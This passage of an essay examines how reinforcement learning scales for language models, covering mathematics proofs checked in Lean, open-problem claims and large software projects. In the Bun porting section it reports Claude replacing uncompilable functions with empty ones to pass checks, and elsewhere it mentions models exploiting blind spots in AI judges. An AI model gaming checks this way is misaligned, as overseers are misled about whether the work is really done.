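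Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments. They compared design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, then trained the same model for 100,000 GPU-hours with the best combination. They measured the success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training data. A sigmoid fitted to the first half of the long run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same half predicted a ceiling of 100%.

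Developers can raise the ceiling by calculating the model's final outputs more precisely, which lifted it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, or by allowing longer answers. Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* therefore recommends treating these scaling laws, for now, as a way to get the most out of a given base model.

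The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and it applies to performance on new problems of the kind the model trains on. AIME scores also rose steadily during the long training run. But when Khatri and colleagues used smaller batches of problems, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, while the success rate on held-out problems like those in training kept rising. More compute can therefore keep improving performance on the kind of problems a model trains on after it has stopped improving performance on other benchmarks.

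### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Laboratories usually report that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord read the numbers off OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute took o1 from about 33% to 66% on the AIME. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the score would reach 100% after a further sixfold increase, so the line must flatten. The middle of a sigmoid looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so these charts are compatible with a ceiling.

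Meta also reports straight-line growth for Muse Spark in both pass@1 and pass@16 on its training tasks. Meta takes the pass@16 growth as a sign that training hasn't made the model's reasoning less varied, though Yue's curves often crossed only at far more than 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that weren't in training, but Meta doesn't say how different those tasks were.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the GURU team) tested whether such curves can forecast progress in other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only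 run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. After training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, the scores of the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A laboratory can apparently forecast how more reinforcement learning will affect the subject it trains on, but has to measure the effect on other subjects. None of these curves covers tasks like producing a research plan.

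### How much a model can learn from one attempt

A pass-or-fail result tells the model very little when it could have guessed the result in advance. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
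| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives at most 1 bit of information on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, a success gives 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, and each failure gives only about 0.01 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits.

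Ord used this limit in another essay that month, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that each token gives a model at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens to solve a competition problem, or perhaps a million on a long programming task, and it gets at most 1 bit at the end. Ord concludes that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

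The 200-step runs described above show how small the total can be. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so a full run had about 1.6 million attempts. Their results contained at most about 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Yet this was enough to improve the model's mathematics.

One explanation is that choosing between methods the model already knows takes far less information than learning new ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. The average number of different approaches to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, and the trained model used binary search every time. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that none of the base model's 16 answers used, although the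 base model might have found it with more attempts.

Ord acknowledges that some bits are worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded almost always matters for the task, whereas much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. Partial credit can also carry more information than a pass-or-fail result, which carries at most 1 bit. The rubric for reproducing the debate experiment had 14 requirements, so a count of how many an attempt met could take 15 values and carry at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. That is still tiny for an attempt of a million tokens. Having a teacher score every token avoids the problem, as long as a capable teacher exists.

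Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that the developers didn't have in mind, so a new model often had abilities nobody had predicted. More importantly, Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce great depth in the chosen tasks but fewer of these unexpected abilities. He cites DeepMind's early Atari programs, which became superhuman at individual games, although training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

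The calculation in bits measures how much a model can learn, not which tasks that learning will help with, so it doesn't establish this. A small amount of information could strengthen a habit that helps with almost everything, such as checking its own work. But if broad competence in law or business requires many separate facts and judgements, pass-or-fail rewards are a very slow way to teach them.

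### What further scaling would cost

Ord's essay on OpenAI's charts also compares reinforcement learning with letting a model think for longer when it answers. He found that 100 times as much thinking raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much training. He guesses, from older estimates of how thinking compares with pretraining, that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

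Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. In Ord's example, if it rises from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining, total compute rises by less than 10%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

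Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord's figures come from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and that better algorithms can steepen the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also thinks labs have probably made their training tasks better and more varied since then. These are good reasons to doubt the exact 10,000-fold figure, but they don't show that returns are now high.

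Reinforcement learning gets cheaper as models get cheaper to run, because a model has to write out its attempts during training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to do calculations grew 2.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold annual growth continued and reinforcement learning kept the same share of that capacity, a 10,000-fold increase would still take about six years.

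### How laboratories divide their compute

The few published figures suggest a rapid shift towards reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. GPU-hours somewhat overstate the amount of calculation in reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, because Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15–35% during pretraining.

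Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) concluded that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods allowed a developer to cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one that previously needed $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

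According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, their improvement over 18 months came from post-training. OpenAI had tried more pretraining with GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

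These comparisons favour reinforcement learning on tasks where its rewards are most reliable. Epoch AI names coding and search among the tasks where GPT-5 did better. Finding out whether this advantage extends to partially verifiable tasks would require comparing the two models on work such as legal advice, graded by experts who don't know which model wrote it.

The shift seems to have continued in 2026, at least for programming. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. This report is second-hand, and a specialised model may not reflect how laboratories train general ones. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because post-training would soon be too large to keep growing so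 much faster than the total compute budget. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

### Which tasks the capability index samples

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to measure overall progress with one number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model ranks higher if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and that a benchmark is difficult if capable models do badly on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together on a single scale. The index can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and it still works after models have nearly perfect scores on older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and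 GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. This is good evidence of steady progress, but the index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to grade. It now uses 59 benchmarks, 13 of which Epoch AI runs itself. Six of those 13 are mathematics tests, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath (a set of very hard problems) as two. Most of the other seven involve programming, science questions, factual recall, games or chess puzzles. The benchmarks run by others include more programming tests and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

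If models improved at 15 points a year on these tests and hardly at all on research strategy, the index would look much the same. It also can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, better data or longer thinking.

### Training longer and thinking longer

A model can also improve without further training if it writes more reasoning before it answers. Comparing an old and a new model at the same number of tokens separates this effect from the effect of training. Ord did this for the first reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning gave only a small boost at a fixed length. Most of the gain came from the model's new ability to use about 30 times as much reasoning. Similarly, with three times as many tokens, o1 roughly matched o3, although o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

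Longer thinking, unlike training, costs the developer money every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore expects much of the remaining progress to make models more expensive to use. Epoch AI answers that the price of any given level of ability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell less steeply, to about a third. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since distilled models do disproportionately well on them and seem more brittle in general.

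Comparing models at equal reasoning length doesn't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking, because training can make longer thinking useful. Epoch AI notes that older models would fail on many long programming tasks however long they thought. Training can also shorten the reasoning a model needs. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised long thinking. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again to improve further.

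Ord's evidence that a hundredfold increase in thinking can raise a score from 20% to 80% comes mainly from the AIME and ARC-AGI, where every answer is either right or wrong. A model can often find a mistake in these tasks by substituting its answer back into the problem or trying a second method. It can also revise a legal strategy for a hundred times as long, but it has only its own judgement for deciding whether the new draft is better.

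## Why mathematics has gone furthest

Mathematicians also rely on judgement when they revise a draft, but they usually agree in the end on whether a proof is correct. This agreement has let developers reward harder and harder work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant for top human experts. In 2026 they began to settle famous open questions.

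### From answers to proofs

Training on mathematics began with problems that have a numerical answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems keep this format even at research level, so a program can still check the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level, which leaves very little room for the test to measure further progress. But each problem already had a known answer, and the score doesn't depend on whether the model's reasoning would convince a mathematician.

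A written proof can't be graded by comparing a final answer with an answer key. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs for six problems, and human markers give each proof up to seven points. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached the silver-medal standard, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems with ordinary written proofs. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Two of its developers described this to Scientific American as progress against hallucination, in which a model makes up answers.

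OpenAI said it had not used a task-specific method and that its new techniques suited work that is hard to verify. Noam Brown pointed out that these proofs run to pages and take experts hours to grade. If OpenAI's account of the method was right, the result mattered far beyond mathematics.

Critics replied online that proofs are not really hard to verify, because anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a program check it. Training may therefore have taught the network to do something similar internally. Specialised programs had done well at Olympiad problems too, which suggests that solving them doesn't require general intelligence. Brown's defenders answered that he only meant proofs are "substantially harder to verify" than a numerical answer, and that OpenAI's models had long been much better at numerical problems than at proofs.

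I think both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "hard". Grading a proof takes experts hours, but they will mostly agree on the result, whereas they can argue about a business strategy for years. What OpenAI trained the model on matters more. If it practised writing proofs and graders scored them, the gold medal shows that developers can build a reward for proofs. It would show transfer only if the model had learned to write proofs by practising something else, and the claim that the method was general doesn't settle this.

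### Proofs that a program can check

One way developers can reward proofs directly is to have the model write them in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean's Mathlib library, which experts have checked, already contains much of known mathematics.

AlphaProof's training loop works as follows:

1. A language model translates a large collection of ordinary problems into Lean statements.
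2. A second model, the prover, searches for a proof or disproof of each statement, and Lean shows after each step what remains to be proved.
3. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the steps in it more likely.
4. The improved prover returns to the statements it failed to settle and now succeeds at some of them.

A lucky guess at the final answer gets no reward here, unlike in RLVR on numerical problems. Training also works despite bad translations, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement that the prover can prove or disprove. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of the problem and trained on those. Some variations were easy enough to solve, so the prover could learn from them even when it couldn't solve the original.

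A bad translation matters much more when people want to know what a model has proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too weak could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and then Lean would accept the proof too.

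### Training a grader for written proofs

The other way is to train a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). DeepSeek trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score, and rewarded it when its scores agreed with those of expert markers. A verifier could learn to give a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults, so DeepSeek added a second step, "meta-verification", to check that the faults it lists are real.

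The verifier's scores then serve as rewards for the model that writes the proofs. This model must also assess its own proof, and part of its reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment. If the proof's quality counts for three-quarters of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment for one quarter, a model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.25 if it rates the proof as worthless and nothing if it rates it as perfect. The model earns the most by finding and correcting its mistakes before it submits the proof.

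As the proofs improve, their remaining faults get harder to spot, so the verifier has to improve too. DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on a difficult proof and uses the combined result as a new training label, without human marking. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a particular gap, 16 independent checks have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of finding it at least once. More checks also produce more false alarms, which meta-verification is meant to filter out.

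However, a verifier that can't recognise a certain kind of gap will miss it no matter how often it reads the proof. Outside mathematics, models have learned to exploit blind spots that several AI judges shared. Proofs are safer because a critic can point to the exact step that fails, and others can check the criticism. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition problems but presents research-level mathematics as a hope for the future.

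Both loops reward the model for writing correct proofs, so neither relies on transfer from problems with numerical answers.

### Open problems

Nobody has a model solution to an open problem, so expert readers or Lean must check any proposed proof. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI was pairing its results with Lean proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to an early version of Astra, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code.

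A company can choose which successes to publish, so a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often models succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems, chosen for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt and a budget of $300. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Its near-perfect score on Tier 4 was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on open problems.

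Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, which shows that many of them were within reach. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure how much the models improved.

OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. The proof is for a fluid that starts at rest and is set in motion by a smooth outside force, which is one of the institute's versions of the problem.

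According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had its model attempt all six of the unsolved prize problems. Up to 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours, and the Navier–Stokes work alone used about 130 billion tokens and cost millions of dollars. The Lean verification took another 17 hours.

It is less clear how much the model relied on other people's ideas. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it became public. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

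On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They claim results on some of the best-known open questions in several fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it considered significant, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but OpenAI may have left out correct results that it found uninteresting.

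### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

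None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In mid-November Buzzard wrote on Xena that nobody had yet run all the necessary checks on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

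Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

The September Navier–Stokes proof has held up better. In October, seven specialists in formal mathematics wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there seemed to be little doubt that it was correct. They based this on the Lean version, because they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

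The most thorough outside check concerns a proof of an even more famous problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read.

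A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out any other unproved assumption in the proof.

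That day Alpöge also claimed, with Buckmaster, that a fluid can break down even with no outside force. This claim is less secure because its proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not released. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside the team had checked it by 22 November.

### Why mathematics and not something else

The most obvious explanation is that a computer can check millions of proofs without consulting the outside world, for example by recruiting patients or waiting for a market to move. Automatic checking was probably necessary for the progress in mathematics, but it can't be sufficient, because proof checkers existed for many years before language models became good at proofs. For most of that time, specialists had to do a great deal of work to put a proof into Lean.

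Improving models have also made mathematics easier to check. Anthropic's model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

This explanation can be tested, because Mathlib covers some fields better than others. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, takes more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. If models do as well in fields that Mathlib covers poorly as in those it covers well, formal checking matters less than it seems to.

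Attempts at a proof are also cheap. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how much it spent on problems it failed to solve.

Being able to run a model many times at little cost is especially useful in mathematics because the proof checker Lean can identify the attempt that worked, whereas a lawyer can't easily find the one good contract among hundreds of drafts. AI's lead in mathematics over other work may therefore look larger than it is, because a model that fails on nearly every attempt can still solve a famous problem.

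The size of the mathematical literature explains less. Models do use it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive retracted a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, because it had only found published solutions. But law and medicine also have large literatures. Reed's point about code is a better version of this explanation, since a published proof, like code, is the work itself rather than a description of it.

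Finally, people have already stated many of the problems precisely. Erdős left hundreds of them, and the Clay Institute spelled out what would count as a solution to Navier–Stokes. In ordinary research, much of the difficulty is finding a question that is both answerable and worth answering. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the October problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when a journalist asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing thousands of precise questions is much easier than knowing which ones matter. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant.

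These explanations account for mathematics' lead best when combined. Attempts at chess also take little compute and can be checked reliably, and medicine has a vast literature, but few subjects have all four advantages.

### Transfer or better checks

Mathematics would be strong evidence for Amodei's view if models had learned to prove theorems without any reward for proofs. But the two published training loops do reward proofs, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its own to tell whether it does too. So far, the results mainly support the view that developers can build checks for more kinds of work. They also show that the small model in *OMEGA*, which almost never found an unfamiliar method, is a poor guide to what much larger systems can do.

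A laboratory could settle this by training a base model only on problems with numerical answers, without Lean or any grader for proofs, and having mathematicians mark its written proofs before and after. If the later proofs were much better, the training on numerical answers would have transferred to writing proofs.

A good mathematics paper is correct and clear, credits earlier work and explains why the result is true. Lean checks only correctness. The Navier–Stokes paper was not readable, which suggests that learning to find correct proofs does not teach a model everything else a good paper needs.

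Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans." Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Avigad and colleagues found most of the written explanations in that release impenetrable.

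This looks like the disputed pattern on a small scale, with rapid progress on what a program can check and slower progress on the rest. But OpenAI released these papers in a hurry, and with more effort it might have produced better ones. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the October papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Avigad and colleagues also praise two other pieces of AI work, on distances between points in the plane and on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because the results added to understanding and other mathematicians built on them.

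### Choosing questions and building theories

Mathematicians often value a solution more for the methods it produces than for the answer. Buckmaster hoped that work on Navier–Stokes would yield "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said in September that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof.

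In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the approach, steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced me", he wrote in a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Claude's contribution went beyond routine calculation, but in this account a person still decided where to look. Maynard was "super excited" that the problem had been solved, but told reporters it was "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

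Building a theory means finding definitions that make many later proofs easier, but a proof can be correct without them. The company Math, Inc. used AI to take over a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres, and its code passed Lean's checks. The original team tried to tidy the code, then decided it was easier to throw it away and write their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, because nobody doubted the theorem and other mathematicians can't easily reuse the code.

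Developers could reward some of this, such as shorter proofs or definitions that help prove other theorems, and Lean could measure both. Rewarding a good choice of question is much harder. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the institute relies on mathematicians' opinions to grade how significant its open problems are. A model could learn to predict those opinions, but mathematicians are sometimes wrong about which questions will matter, and it can take decades to find out.

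## Software, computer use and unfamiliar games

A program can at least partly check software, office work and simple games, but none of them has all the advantages of mathematics. Poor code can pass tests, office tasks are hard to practise, and skill at an unfamiliar game may have little relevance to real jobs.

### Programming tasks that models can check themselves

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that models had become far better at "easy-and-cheap-to-verify" programming tasks than standard measurements suggested. For these tasks, a model can write a set of tests, run them at little cost and see from the results what to fix next. His estimates cover only those tasks that also need few ideas beyond what is already on the internet.

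Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon at 50% reliability was about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's, and possibly more than 100 times. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long. He estimated the horizon of public models in March at between a month and several years of human work.

Greenblatt's evidence included a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, and his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, along with an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. On a hard AI research task, by contrast, an agent made a few days' to a bit over a week's progress, mainly because it was poor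 at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Greenblatt didn't name the tasks, so nobody else can check these judgements.

Greenblatt thinks models do better on tasks that are easy to check for two reasons. Developers can train on these tasks, and the model can test its own work as it goes, so its mistakes rarely ruin the project. He suspects that the model's own testing matters more. In his view, models do much worse on tasks that only the developer can check, but not much worse than that on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, a large gap between software and other work needn't mean that skills fail to transfer, because a model with the same skills would do better wherever it could test its work. But he also thinks that taste, or making good decisions when the right answer isn't obvious, doesn't transfer well between subjects and is improving more slowly than general ability.

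A commenter on the post offered a rival explanation, that these projects are easy to split up and delegate. Someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, look up what the original does and fix that part without understanding the rest, so a large team could finish the project even if nobody stayed for more than a few days. The commenter therefore suggested measuring the horizon by how long each member of such a team would need to stay, which might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt thought a few days was reasonably likely on that definition, but added that models with short horizons by this measure could still have large effects.

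The two explanations make different predictions about software that has thorough tests but is hard to divide, such as a database that runs on many machines. If models can do months of work on such software too, the tests matter most. If they manage only days, Greenblatt's horizon mostly reflects how people can organise certain projects.

Greenblatt expects a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. If every hour of work carried the same small risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times as long as the 90% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). He expects a wider gap, which means that some tasks are much harder for models than others of the same length, probably because they need judgement at some point.

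### Porting Bun in 11 days

A larger project followed in May. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the work took 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

Sumner ran up to 64 copies of an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 at a time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another corrected them. The first complete version of the code didn't work at all. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until every test passed on all six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

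Willison points out that the port depended on Bun's tests being written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. They made more than a million individual checks. For anything the tests didn't cover, Claude could also consult the original code, a reference that few projects have.

Even so, Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One arose because the Zig code updated a list inside a safety check. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the released version of a program, so the update was missing there, although the version that developers tested worked. Claude also took shortcuts to pass checks. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, it replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. He then told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

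The port shows that models can complete very large projects when their work can be checked well and an engineer is watching. It is weaker evidence that skill on short tasks transfers to long ones, because Sumner's system divided the work into thousands of small repairs, which fits the delegation explanation. He also doesn't say whether Claude had practised translating programs during training.

### Passing tests and writing good code

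Most programmers don't have a million checks and a working original, so a person has to decide whether a change is good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how far this judgement differs from the results of automatic tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

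Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

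Some of the rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems (61 and 60 of 95), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

METR's study also offers evidence on whether models improve more slowly at work that is harder to check. The maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. But when METR counted only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence is inconclusive. METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

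The tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 didn't solve them consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used a different name.

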